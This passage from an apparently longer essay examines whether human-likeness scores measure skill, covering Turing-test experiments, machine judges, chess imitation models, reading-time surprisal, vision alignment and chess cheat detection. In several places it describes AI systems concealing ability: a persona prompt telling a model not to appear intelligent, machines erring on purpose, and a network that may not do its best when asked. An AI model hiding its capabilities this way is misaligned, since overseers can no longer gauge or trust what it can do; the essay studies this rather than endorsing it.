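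Segersven and Henttonen treat the test as a measure of whether a system can pass as a member of a particular group, which depends on the judges' idea of AI as well as on the model. The model passed under a criterion much like Jones and Bergen's, but with only 36 final verdicts, the result is compatible with judges who would be right about two times in three in a larger study. The pass also doesn't put a limit on the model's abilities, because the prompt told it not to appear intelligent.

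In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) narrowed the human reference to one person. Their program imitated one of the paper's authors, using ten years of the author's personal messages, and the judges were the author's friends and colleagues. In 10 rounds, the program competed with a friend who was also imitating the author, and judges took the program for the author in seven. In 20 rounds, it competed with the author, and judges chose the author in 13. Neither result differs significantly from chance, so both are weak evidence of how good the program is.

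The design is still useful for thinking about the ceiling. When two imitators compete, the better one wins more than half the time, and the program can keep improving until it is as convincing as the author. With the best possible judge, the program could win at most half its games against the author, and it might do worse if it knew too much. To pass, it has to forget roughly what the author has forgotten, because someone who could quote every message they had sent in the last ten years would not sound like a friend.

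### Machines as judges

Some programs are better judges than people. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of programs on 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games. The programs had to say which conversation in each pair was with a human. The people who had played those games were right about 55% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right 89% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 78%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 76%. Several smaller or older models did no better than guessing.

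GPTZero also classified the witnesses' side of single conversations and was right 77% of the time. By the formula for the best possible judge, this implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.55, give or take sampling error, between the human witnesses and the pooled machine witnesses. The human judges missed most of that difference.

The persona made both human and language-model judges less accurate. Human judges were right 69% of the time when the machine had no persona and 40% when it had one. Accuracy fell from 96% to 59% for Opus 4.6 and from 93% to 58% for GPT-5.5. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. It uses how probable each word would be for a language model, and the persona apparently left that pattern intact while changing what the witness claimed to be and how it came across. A persona-prompted model therefore wins about 60% of its games when people judge and about 41%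 when Opus 4.6 judges the same transcripts.

These numbers may somewhat overstate the machine judges' ability. The best judges are newer than the models they were judging, and Hager and colleagues suggest that they may have been trained on text from those models. A judge might not do as well against witnesses of its own generation. On the other hand, the programs could only read conversations that someone else had conducted, and a judge that asked its own questions might do better.

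GPTZero identified ELIZA correctly in only 59% of pairs, whereas Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified it every time. ELIZA doesn't write like a language model, so a detector of language-model text has little to detect. With GPTZero as the judge, ELIZA would seem the most human of the systems in Jones and Bergen's experiment, and the two most capable models would look plainly artificial.

A stronger judge makes the test stricter without making it a better guide to ability. GPTZero can still flag a machine that claims not to know chemistry because of its word choice, which has no obvious connection with how much chemistry it knows. A developer could then restore the machine's score by training it to choose words as people do, without changing its knowledge of chemistry.

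The same problem can arise in scoring the judges. In 1996 Stuart Watt proposed an inverse Turing test, with a machine as the judge. The machine would pass if it did as well as human judges, because that would suggest that it pictured people and machines as humans do. By this standard the small model GPT-5.4-mini, set to reason at length, does very well, since it was right 55.1% of the time, against 54.6% for people. GPTZero, at 89%, is a poor match for human judges. Watt allowed that a score above the human one might come from a different kind of intelligence that was better at the task. Hager and colleagues instead rank the judges by accuracy, which puts GPTZero first.

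## Whether imitating a human can take more than human ability

A likeness score is highest at the human level, but a machine may need more than human ability to get there. Suppose a forger wants to pass off a drawing as the work of a six-year-old. The best possible forgery looks exactly like a child's drawing, but getting the wobbly lines and odd proportions right may take much more skill than the child has. If imitating people is hard in the same way, any machine with a perfect score is superhuman at something, though we can't tell from the score what it is.

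### Why text can be harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives a well-known argument that learning from human text has no ceiling at the human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, was answering people who thought that a language model could never become smarter than the authors it learns from. His argument has four steps:

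1. A language model learns by predicting text. It gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training rewards it for the probability it gave to the token that really came next.
2. Much of that text records things its authors spent hours working out, or learned by observing the world, such as the results of an experiment.
3. The model sees only the text so far, so to predict the rest it must work out what the author already knew.
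4. Some text is therefore harder to predict than to write, and training goes on rewarding improvement after the model has matched the author's ability.

Yudkowsky's example is a list in which each line gives a number and then the two primes that multiply to make it. An author can pick 631 and 787 and multiply them once to get 496,597. The model is given 496,597 first and has to find the primes. If it tries each prime in order, it succeeds on the 115th. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them easily, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. If the primes came first in the list, the model would only have to multiply. Tom Shlomi, commenting on the post, pointed out that texts often describe outcomes before the events that led to them.

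An actress who knew a man well enough to predict his mistakes could play him perfectly without being as error-prone as he is.

There is evidence that language models can predict text better than people can. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared the two on ordinary web text and found that even small models, such as GPT-2-large, did better. But that doesn't make GPT-2-large smarter than a person. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that models may predict better because they store more general knowledge than people can, and that a model that predicts well may still plan poorly.

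Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agrees that models need not stop at the human level but rejects Yudkowsky's claim that GPT-4's training task is harder than being a human. He thinks the comparison makes no sense unless we specify how well each task has to be done. GPT-4 predicts web text better than people can, but it can't do what a person does all day. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only that being human is not enough to solve the prediction task.

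Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, compares the task to a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's next move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard, but a player can win a third of the games by guessing. The difficulty of a perfect score therefore shows little about a system that scores far below it, and Christiano thought that GPT-4 was nowhere near the limit of prediction.

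### Passing for a person is easier than predicting one

The argument about prediction doesn't carry over directly to an indistinguishability test because, as Yudkowsky himself points out, predicting a particular thing is usually harder than producing a realistic one. He imagines asking someone to make up random words and getting the answer "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". A predictor that gave "mongo" a 20% chance after the first three words would need an extraordinary grasp of that person's mind. A machine in an imitation game can make up any four silly words, because the judge doesn't know which ones the human would have chosen.

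Yudkowsky makes the same contrast with generative adversarial networks, a kind of indistinguishability test in which one program produces samples and a second, the judge, tries to tell them from real ones. Suppose each real sample pairs a scrambled code with the text it came from, and scrambling is easy but unscrambling is practically impossible. A predictor that sees the code first has to unscramble it to predict the text, but an imitator can choose the text first and then scramble it.

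Christiano notes that imitation is even harder than prediction if the imitator has to continue a text that someone else began. Given only the scrambled code for a text, it would have to recover the original, since the judge can scramble any answer and compare the result with the code. The judge in a Turing test does supply the openings, but the human witness can't unscramble the code either, so a machine that answers "no idea" is a good match. The difficulty of unscrambling therefore doesn't prove that passing the test takes more than human ability.

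Imitating a human in live conversation doesn't inherently take more than human ability. If a second person from the same pool as the human witnesses took the machine's place, even the best possible judge could only guess, so that person would get a perfect score. A machine that works differently from a person may still need more than human ability, because it must work out what comes naturally to people, much as an adult forger needs great skill to draw like a six-year-old.

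A test can require more than human ability if the human had advantages that the machine lacks. For example, if the judge compares an essay that a person wrote over a week with one that the machine must write in a minute, the machine has to work at superhuman speed to match the person's essay.

### Many people and their limits

A perfect score is harder to reach when the human witnesses are varied. The best possible judge knows that real witnesses differ, and so can detect a machine that always imitates the same student. To match the pool, the machine has to imitate a nurse in some games and an electrician in others, each as often as that kind of person appears among the humans. A single system that can do this has broader knowledge than any one witness.

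Kulveit calls GPT-4 "width superhuman" for a similar reason, since it models the writing of all of humanity. He adds that humanity would probably do better at the same task if each person studied one other person in depth. GPT-4's breadth is therefore superhuman compared with an individual, but perhaps not with an organised group. A judge talking to the system while it imitates the nurse would see only a nurse's knowledge, not this breadth.

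Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that just specifying human limits to a machine is as hard as any problem in AI. They define AI problems as those that all humans together could solve, and call an AI problem "AI-complete" if every other AI problem can be efficiently converted into it. They count the Turing test as AI-complete because a judge can ask about any AI problem. A machine could pass the test if it had a full specification of human limits, covering which questions a person can answer in a given time and which answers people are likely to give. Writing that specification is therefore at least as hard as passing the test, and so at least as hard as any AI problem.

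This works if the specification covers every human, because it would then include the answers of all the experts, but it doesn't work for an ordinary witness. If the judge asks for a proof that only a few mathematicians could give, the witness will decline, and the machine can pass by declining too. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's title for this passage, "Avoiding Superintelligence requires Superintelligence", also goes too far. By their definition, humans can collectively solve every AI problem, so a task as hard as those problems could still be within human reach.

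A rough specification is much easier to write. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recommend some limits themselves, and Jones and Bergen's prompt described an ignorant persona in a few words.

An AI can fool ordinary judges in a short test without coming close to perfect imitation. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) reports 72,191 Turing-like tests on six tasks, including conversation, image captions and colour estimation. The AI systems came close to convincing the 1,916 human judges, but even simple AI judges were better than people at telling AI answers from human ones. How well the systems imitated humans barely correlated with their performance on conventional measures. This suggests that fooling ordinary judges doesn't take great general ability, since the more able systems would otherwise have been better imitators.

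### Whether imitators stay at their teachers' level

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, asked the related question of whether a system that learns only by imitating people can outperform them. He remarked that he had found little discussion of it.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this question with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They used games from the website Lichess to train several versions of a model, ChessFormer, each on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The model learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without seeing a board or being given the rules.

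The models played better than the players they had learned from only at low temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts the players would. Near 0, it nearly always plays the move it gives the highest probability. At 0.001, the models that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 takes about 95% of the points against one rated 1000.

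Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a perfect learner can't beat its best teacher at a temperature of 1, because it copies the average of its teachers' play and an average can't exceed the highest number in it. Low temperatures can help because they act like a majority vote. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six worse moves, each 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model also finds the best move 40% of the time. Near 0, it always does, because the players' errors are scattered, which leaves the best move as the most common choice. If the players instead fell for the same trap 60% of the time, the model near 0 would always fall for it and would play worse than they do.

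The model plays better than its teachers by no longer imitating them exactly. In the position with scattered errors, the total variation distance between the players and the low-temperature model is 0.6, so the best possible judge would be right 80% of the time after seeing one move. The chess result is therefore compatible with the ceiling on likeness scores.

But the model that had learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in those players' moves. They also stress that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. A rating of 1500 is ordinary on Lichess, so even the models that surpassed the players they learned from were not close to the best human players.

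Later work by some of the same researchers found other ways for an imitator to outperform those it imitates. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places and had simulated experts write about them. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model trained on their writing that always gave its most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time.

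A model can also become more accurate than the experts it imitates if they write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 50% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer's rates are the reverse. Each is right 70% of the time overall. If each writes only about their own subject, a model that copies them exactly is right 90% of the time on both. If they write equally about both subjects, it is right only 70% of the time. In the experiments, the model came close to perfect accuracy with enough such experts, even when each knew just 1% of the facts.

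The hardest questions required combining two facts that no single expert knew. A model answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly. The model thus surpassed every individual teacher, although two of the experts could have reached the same answers by talking to each other. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", so the experiments don't show whether pure imitation can produce a skill that the teachers lack even as a group.

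The question matters less for the language models people use now, because their developers don't rely on imitation alone. A reader who reviewed *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* in 2024 wrote that the limits of a model trained only to predict human text are an academic question, because models also learn from synthetic data and human feedback.

### What a perfect pass would show

If a machine got a perfect score in a long test against the best possible judge, it could do in conversation whatever the human witnesses did. If it were a single system and the witnesses had varied backgrounds, its knowledge would also be broader than any one witness's. The machine might have further abilities that it didn't show, just as an actress can know more than her character, but the score would not prove this, because a second person in the machine's place would get the same score.

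Mistakes don't settle whether imitating a human takes more than human ability either. A machine may give the wrong sum from Turing's dialogue on purpose, or it may add as people do and really forget to carry. Kulveit thinks the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that causes it, so a machine that really forgets is as plausible as one that pretends.

How a machine was built is better evidence of what it might be hiding. A faithful copy of one person's brain would probably have little to hide except speed, whereas a system that has learned from the writing of millions of people probably knows far more than the character it plays. The most direct check is to stop the game and ask the machine for the correct sum, though this works only if the machine then does its best.

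## Measured cases in which likeness and skill part company

Arithmetic alone establishes the ceiling on likeness scores for the best possible judge, but experiments can show whether real machines have become skilled enough for their scores to start falling as skill increases. This requires measuring both how closely the same systems match people and how good they are at the task. Researchers have done so in chess, reading, image recognition and writing, with results ranging from a clear peak in likeness to no visible peak.

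### Chess moves

Chess suits this question because programs have been stronger than any human since the mid-2000s, and websites have recorded a vast number of human games. The usual measure of likeness is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from real games in which a program picks the same move as the human player.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), by Reid McIlroy-Young, Siddhartha Sen, Jon Kleinberg and Ashton Anderson, examines how a chess program's strength relates to its success at matching human moves. It introduces Maia, a variant of the self-taught program AlphaZero that was trained on human games to predict the next human move instead of finding the winning one. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, Maia predicted human moves more accurately than existing engines, which play to win. Those engines were far better players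 than the people whose moves they were predicting, so greater skill went with less likeness to human play.

Suppose that in one position 60% of players find the best move, while in another 60% fall for a trap and 40% find the best move. An engine that always plays the best move matches 60% of players in the first position and 40% in the second. A program that always plays the most common human move matches 60% in both. So a weak program raises its match rate when it learns the moves most people find, but a strong program lowers its match rate when it learns to avoid the traps most people fall into.

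The Maia team trained separate versions of its model, labelled 1100 to 1900, on players of different strength. Each version best fitted players near its own level. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) therefore combined the versions into one baseline by using whichever was closest to the players' rating, so a game between players rated 1480 went to Maia-1500.

Newer models have replaced the 2020 versions. Maia-2 covers all skill levels with a single network. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced Maia-3, which learned from fast blitz games played on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. It is a different system from the ChessFormer of the *Transcendence* experiments. *Matilda* (2026) compared Maia-2 with two sizes of Maia-3 on the same human decisions, taken from slower rapid games. The table shows how often each model's first choice matched the move the person played.

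| Rating of the human players | Maia-2 | Maia-3, 23 million parameters | Maia-3, 79 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 48.7% | 51.9% | 52.1% |
| 1500–1800 | 51.3% | 54.6% | 55.1% |
| 2100–2300 | 51.8% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| 2500–2800 | 52.0% | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| Above 2800 | 48.5% | 56.8% | 58.0% |

In one case among these figures, likeness and ability probably rise together. The larger Maia-3 predicts the moves of the weakest players only 0.2 points better than the smaller one, but it is 2.4 points better on players rated 2500 to 2800. A likely reason is that strong players more often choose a move because it is good, so a model with more chess ability can predict them better. Weak players' mistakes are more scattered, so chess ability helps less in predicting them.

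All three models do worse on players above 2800. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes how Maia-2 sorts players into 11 rating groups, the highest of which starts at 2000. Maia-2 therefore can't distinguish a player rated 2100 from one rated 2900, which partly explains its decline. Maia-3 doesn't use such coarse groups but also does worse, perhaps because few people play at that level and it had little to learn from. *Matilda* acknowledges that Maia-3 learned only from blitz games but had to predict rapid ones, so the comparison may understate what it can do.

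A model can become much more humanlike without playing any better, and match rates don't directly measure how well it plays. *Otter* (2026) added the clock and the history of the game to a model that had previously seen only the position. Its match rate rose from 47.6% to 55.2%, about two points above the 53.3% published for Maia-2, though that lead is less certain than the rise because the two models were tested on different games. Players make mistakes with ten seconds left that they wouldn't make with ten minutes. Knowing the clock helps a program predict those mistakes but not find the best move.

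The Maia chess models also separate capability from displayed behaviour more cleanly than a persona does. *Playing Dumb* gives Maia-2 the same position and changes only the rating group, which is always the same for the player to move and the opponent. With the same weights, the network predicts a novice's moves in one run and a strong club player's in the next. Someone who saw only the novice's moves would badly underestimate what the network can do.

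### What a match rate leaves out

Move-matching accuracy can rank a program that is easy to tell from a person above an indistinguishable one. In the earlier position, players find the best move 40% of the time and choose each of six worse moves 10% of the time. A program that always names the best move matches a randomly chosen player 40% of the time. A program that chooses each move as often as the players do matches only 22% of the time, because it has to guess which move that player chose. Even the best possible judge could never tell this second program from a person, but would catch the first after a few positions. *UniMaia* (2026) also reports the probability that a model gave to the human's move, but in this example the scores on that measure are the same, 40% and 22%.

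A match rate rewards a model for finding the typical human choice, much as Saxena and colleagues' formula did in the household survey. The rate also can't reach 100%, because people facing the same position choose different moves. Nobody knows the exact maximum, so it's hard to say how far a rate of 57% falls short of human likeness.

The measure is coarse in other ways too. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) trained Maia-2 further on individual players' games to capture their styles, but mean accuracy improved by only 0.5%. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* extended likeness to include how long a player thinks and when the player resigns, which earlier engines had not modelled. An engine that chose exactly the moves a person would but spent half a second on each would still be easy to tell from a human.

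### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the professionals watching. One of AlphaGo's networks, trained on human games to predict what a human would play, estimated the chance of a human choosing this move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it because the rest of the program rated it as a good move, and won the game.

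This move would have sharply lowered AlphaGo's likeness score. Suppose a judge knows that a human had a 1-in-10,000 chance of playing it and that AlphaGo was certain to. Starting from even odds, the judge would be 99.99% sure after this one move that the player was the machine.

But the same network would have given a tiny probability to most terrible moves too, so the low probability did not show that the move was good. A likeness score cannot distinguish a brilliant move from an awful one if people rarely play either. The rest of the game showed that this move was good.

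Lee won the fourth game with his 78th move, which AlphaGo had again given a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The judge's rule would have classified Lee as a machine. The estimate was based on a large number of ordinary strong players, and the best individual can differ from them almost as much as a superhuman program does.

Move 37 proves little on its own. People picked it out afterwards because it was remarkable, and the 1 in 10,000 figure was a network's estimate, not a frequency measured among professionals. The chess results are better evidence of a general pattern because they cover very large numbers of ordinary positions. Move 37 adds an example of a good move that was unlike human play and that strong players had not considered likely.

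### Reading times

People read more slowly when a word surprises them, and a language model can be used to measure that surprise. A word's surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Researchers record how long people spend on each word of a text and test how well a model's surprisals account for those times. If the fit is good, the words that surprise people tend to be the ones to which the model gave low probabilities.

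The skill measure is perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as someone guessing among 20 equally likely words, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared how well language models predict text with how well they predict human reading times. They tested five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models, two openly available families, on two sets of reading times. Within each family, models that predicted text better were always worse at predicting reading times. Each time perplexity (which is lower when a model predicts text better) fell by the same proportion, the fit to reading times worsened by about the same amount. An earlier study had found this pattern in GPT-2.

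Oh and Schuler then looked at where the larger models went wrong. The models underestimated how long people took to read names and overestimated how long they took to read small grammatical words such as "might" and "and".

Oh and Schuler attribute these errors to the larger models' tendency to memorise sequences from their training text, a modest superhuman ability. Suppose a sentence ends with the name of a minor nineteenth-century chancellor. A model that has memorised the history books might assign the name a probability of 90%, a surprisal of about 0.15 bits. A reader who has never heard of the man might assign it a probability of 0.1%, about 10 bits, and would slow down. The statistical fit spreads a fixed total of reading time over all the words, so underestimating the time spent on names leads to overestimating the time spent on other words, including grammatical ones.

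A follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times* (Oh, 2023), found where the fit to human readers peaks by varying the amount of training text and the size of the model separately. Most models of a size typical at the time fitted human reading times best after about two billion tokens of training text, and further training made them less like human readers. Among fully trained small models, those that predicted text better also fitted reading times better, up to a tipping point after which the fit got worse. The smallest models fitted badly because they predicted text too poorly, so likeness and skill rose together until that point.

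A person who read or heard 20,000 words a day would need about 200 years to take in two billion tokens. So the model's likeness to human readers peaks only after it has had far more practice than any of them, and a human amount of experience doesn't give it a human level of reading skill.

Likeness also depends on which people a model is compared with. A model learns by predicting what writers wrote, and the larger models were better at that, so they became more like writers and less like readers. The two groups differ because a writer already knows, for example, the chancellor's name, which a reader may not. A model therefore can't score well on likeness to both at once.

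The models in these results, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, date from 2019 to 2022, whereas today's systems also learn from human feedback and from text that other models wrote. A new experiment is needed to test whether they continue the same downward trend. If the explanation from memorised names is right, they should, unless developers train a model specifically to match human surprise.

### Recognising images

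In vision, the likeness measure compares how people and networks do a task, because both may get the right answer in different ways. A network might recognise a dog by its fur texture while a person looks at its face. Researchers can ask people which parts of a picture help them recognise it, work out which parts most affect the network's answer, and compare the two maps.

In *Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (2022), Thomas Fel, Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and a colleague compared a large set of networks with people. They found that the more accurate networks agreed less with people about which parts of the picture mattered. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) looked at a longer history in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. They report that as networks became more accurate, they at first became more like primates,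 both in what they perceived and in how well they predicted the activity of primate brains. On three benchmarks, that agreement has now levelled off, and in some cases is getting worse, as the networks reach human or superhuman accuracy.

This is a weaker version of the rise and fall that the arithmetic predicts. Only the cases of decline show a fall after a peak, since likeness would also level off if it had simply stopped depending on skill. Linsley and colleagues suggest that the networks may have adopted visual strategies that differ from those of primates. Their interest is in neuroscience, where researchers had hoped that better AI would automatically give them better models of the brain.

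People supply the labels for most image collections, so a network's accuracy is the rate at which it agrees with the labels people settled on. "Superhuman accuracy" means that the network agrees with those labels more often than an individual person does. A network gets no credit for giving the right answer when a label is wrong, so this measure of skill also has a human ceiling, though one well above the average person's performance.

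The decline in agreement that Fel and his colleagues found came from training that rewarded only correct labels, and it can be avoided. When they also trained networks to attend to the parts of a picture that people find useful, the networks agreed more with people and recognised objects more accurately. *When AI “thinks” like us*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, describes AligNet, a more recent system that adds the way people group concepts to existing vision models, partly because machines often cope less robustly than humans with unfamiliar cases. People are still better than machines at some parts of seeing, and copying them there can improve likeness and skill together.

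### Summaries and captions

The standard likeness scores for writing have long been formulas that count the words or short phrases a machine's text shares with a human-written reference. The best-known are ROUGE, for summaries, and BLEU, for translations and captions.

Suppose the human headline is "Flood shuts village library until May", and summaries are scored by the share of its words they contain. One program writes "Flood shuts village school until May", which gets the building wrong but scores 83% because it contains five of the six words. Another writes "The library will reopen in May after repairs to its flooded ground floor", which is true and more informative but scores 33% because it shares only "library" and "May".

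*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Tanya Goyal, Junyi Jessy Li and Greg Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3, which received only a description of the task, with models trained on large collections of news summaries. Readers strongly preferred GPT-3's summaries, even though they overlapped less with the reference summaries written by people than the trained models' summaries did.

The trained models had learned to write like the reference summaries, which were not especially good. A score that compares a text with a reference can't recognise when the text is better than the reference. This score failed at a modest level of skill, because GPT-3 only had to write better than those particular summaries, not better than a good journalist.

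GPT-3 is long out of date, and so is the reliance on overlap scores. Evaluators now often show two texts to people, or to another language model, and ask which is better. Unlike an overlap score, which is highest when a summary matches the human reference, this method can rank a summary above every reference. But the ranking depends on the judge's taste, so a judge who likes long, confident summaries will favor them.

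The same formula appears in the largest recent set of imitation tests. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a preprint with 72,191 Turing-like tests, was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026 as *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026). It found that imitation barely correlated with conventional measures of performance, but the comparison behind this finding is narrower than a direct test of whether likeness and skill are separate.

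The researchers compared imitation and performance scores in one of their six tasks, writing captions for photographs. They measured imitation by detectability, the average of judges' accuracy in recognising human captions and their accuracy in recognising machine captions. Detectability is 0.5 for a perfect imitator and 1 for an obvious machine. They measured performance with BLEU and CIDEr, which also reward agreement with captions that people wrote. Some pairs of programs were equally hard to detect but had different captioning scores. The program GIT had a higher captioning score than BLIP, but judges found BLIP's captions harder to recognise as a machine's.

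These performance measures are themselves likeness scores, because they reward a program for using the words that people used. So the comparison shows that two measures of likeness to humans disagree, but it can't show how likeness relates to skill. The study also had at most nine captioning programs. With nine, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

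*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* includes a photograph of a man sitting on a beach with his back to the camera and a child whose head appears beside him. GPT-4 described the scene correctly and at length, including a child buried up to the neck in sand. A person wrote that the man seemed to have taken off his own head and that the boy's head belonged to him. GPT-4's answer is a fuller inventory of the picture, but it misses what makes the photograph funny, which people are good at noticing. The difference here reflects a human skill that the machine lacked, so not every departure from human answers is a sign of superiority.

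### Judges in the same tests

Likeness and skill go together in some of the other tasks but not in all of them. In object detection, people and programs named three things they saw in a picture. Detectron, a program from Facebook, fooled the judges 49% of the time, compared with 35% for the second-best program. It also does very well on the standard accuracy measure for finding objects. The researchers note that it often picked the same three prominent objects as people did. There is hardly any room to be better than a person at naming prominent objects, so a program keeps becoming more humanlike as it improves.

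OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model much more capable than most of the specialised programs, produced answers with detectability between 0.44 and 0.56 on all six tasks, so judges were close to guessing. Short tests with weak evidence produce this plateau, because a judge who sees one colour word or one caption can't see what else a model knows. The scores don't show that GPT-4o is exactly as capable as the average person.

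Human judges read transcripts of Blenderbot, an older Meta chatbot, talking to copies of itself. They called it human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for real people talking to each other. ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 was slightly easier to detect than Blenderbot, although it was more capable. When simple programs did the judging, Blenderbot went from the hardest chatbot to spot to the easiest. The ranking depended heavily on who was judging, and it did not follow ability for either kind of judge.

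These judges read finished conversations and could not ask questions. The researchers also ran a live version, in which each judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 through a mobile app, and every judge identified the machine correctly. They say this was because GPT-3.5 struggled to express human feelings, sometimes announced that it was an AI, and differed from people in the length and timing of its messages. They also mention that an AI can easily discuss technical terms in chemistry and physics that most people find hard. Only this last cause involves superhuman skill, and the experiment doesn't show how much it contributed.

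In a repeat of the live test using Meta's LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled, judges no longer got everything right, though they improved as the conversations grew longer. Disabling the safeguards presumably didn't teach the model any chemistry, so most of GPT-3.5's failure in this test may have come from how it behaved in conversation.

In a variation of the live test, the researchers asked the human players to pretend to be machines, and judges still told them apart from the real machine every time. Turing had expected arithmetic to give such people away, but the study suggests that, more generally, people couldn't reproduce the precise patterns of an AI's behaviour. Scoring the humans by their likeness to GPT-3.5 would have given them very low marks without measuring their intelligence.

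### Catching chess cheats

Chess officials and websites use the difference between human and superhuman play to detect cheating. A player who secretly consults an engine plays better than their rating predicts, and the record of moves can show it. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has developed one of the best-known detection methods. It estimates how often a player of a given rating would choose the move an engine ranks first, and how serious the player's mistakes would usually be. It then measures how far a suspect's games depart from these estimates.

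If players rated 1500 choose the engine's favourite move 40% of the time in positions with a real choice, an honest player at that rating will match the engine about 40 times over 100 such moves, with a standard deviation of about 5. A player who matches it 65 times is five standard deviations above the average, which would happen by luck less than once in a million tries.

Another player who matched the engine only 15 times would be just as far from the typical 1500-rated human, but nobody would suspect that player of using an engine. A likeness score would give both players the same low mark. The cheating detector can tell them apart because it also compares their moves with the engine's, which shows the direction in which each player differs from the typical human. A superhuman player's moves do contain evidence of superhuman skill, but a likeness score discards it by reducing every difference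 to a distance from the human.

The same approach works on a machine that plays openly. If a new program matched a strong engine's moves far more often than any human does, and matched human moves less often, an observer could conclude, without watching it win, that it was better than people. But the observer would need an engine at least roughly as strong as the program. A much weaker engine would count some of the program's best moves as errors. This already happens when the reference is human play, as when a network trained on human games rated Move 37 improbable.

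Even in chess, matches with engine moves need careful interpretation. Strong players match engines more often than weak ones even when nobody cheats, so the expected rate has to depend on the player's rating, which may be months out of date for a fast-improving teenager. Players also memorise long opening sequences that engines recommend. Studies of human move prediction commonly leave out the first ten moves, five by each player, to reduce this kind of noise.

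Among a million honest players, about 1,350 would by chance cross a threshold set three standard deviations above the average. Investigators who screen many players therefore need a higher threshold, or other evidence such as a phone in a pocket, before they accuse anyone.

A careful cheat can defeat the method of counting engine matches, just as a persona defeats an imitation game. A player who follows the engine on every move is easy to catch, but one who consults it only once, at the decisive moment, adds at most one match in about forty moves, which can't be distinguished from chance variation.

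## What alien competence is

Strong chess engines play differently from people, which is how officials catch players who secretly consult them. But "differently" can mean several things. Alien competence can depart from the human kind in any of four respects:

- Method: the system reaches its answers by different steps. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second.
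- Pattern of errors: the system goes wrong in different places, or by different amounts.
- Concepts: the system relies on distinctions that people don't make and may have no words for.
- Profile of strengths and weaknesses: abilities that go together in people come apart in the system. A pocket calculator can multiply nine-digit numbers but can't count the apples in a bowl.

A system can be alien in one respect, such as its pattern of errors, and ordinary in the others. An adding machine might work through the columns from right to left and carry, as children learn to do at school. It might also get as many sums right as a careful clerk and do best on the same kinds of sum. But the clerk's mistakes come from forgetting to carry, while the machine's come from a loose wire that sometimes changes a digit at random.

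AlphaZero is a real example of a partial match. It learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it examines far more positions than a person can. Yet McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could read many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity.

### Seagulls and aeroplanes

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French devised a thought experiment about judging alien competence by likeness. He imagined a Nordic island where the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight. Moving through the air isn't enough, because a thrown pebble does that. Staying aloft isn't enough either, because smoke and balloons do that. Nor is having wings and feathers, because penguins have both and can't fly.

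The philosophers give up on a definition and adopt a Seagull Test, modelled on Turing's. They track a real seagull on one radar screen and an inventor's machine on another, and may run any experiment they like. The machine passes if they can never tell which is which.

Snowballs and soap bubbles rightly fail this test, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds. French thought that perhaps only seagulls from that island would pass. He concluded that the islanders were testing for flight as Nordic seagulls practise it, and that Turing's game likewise tests for intelligence as humans practise it.

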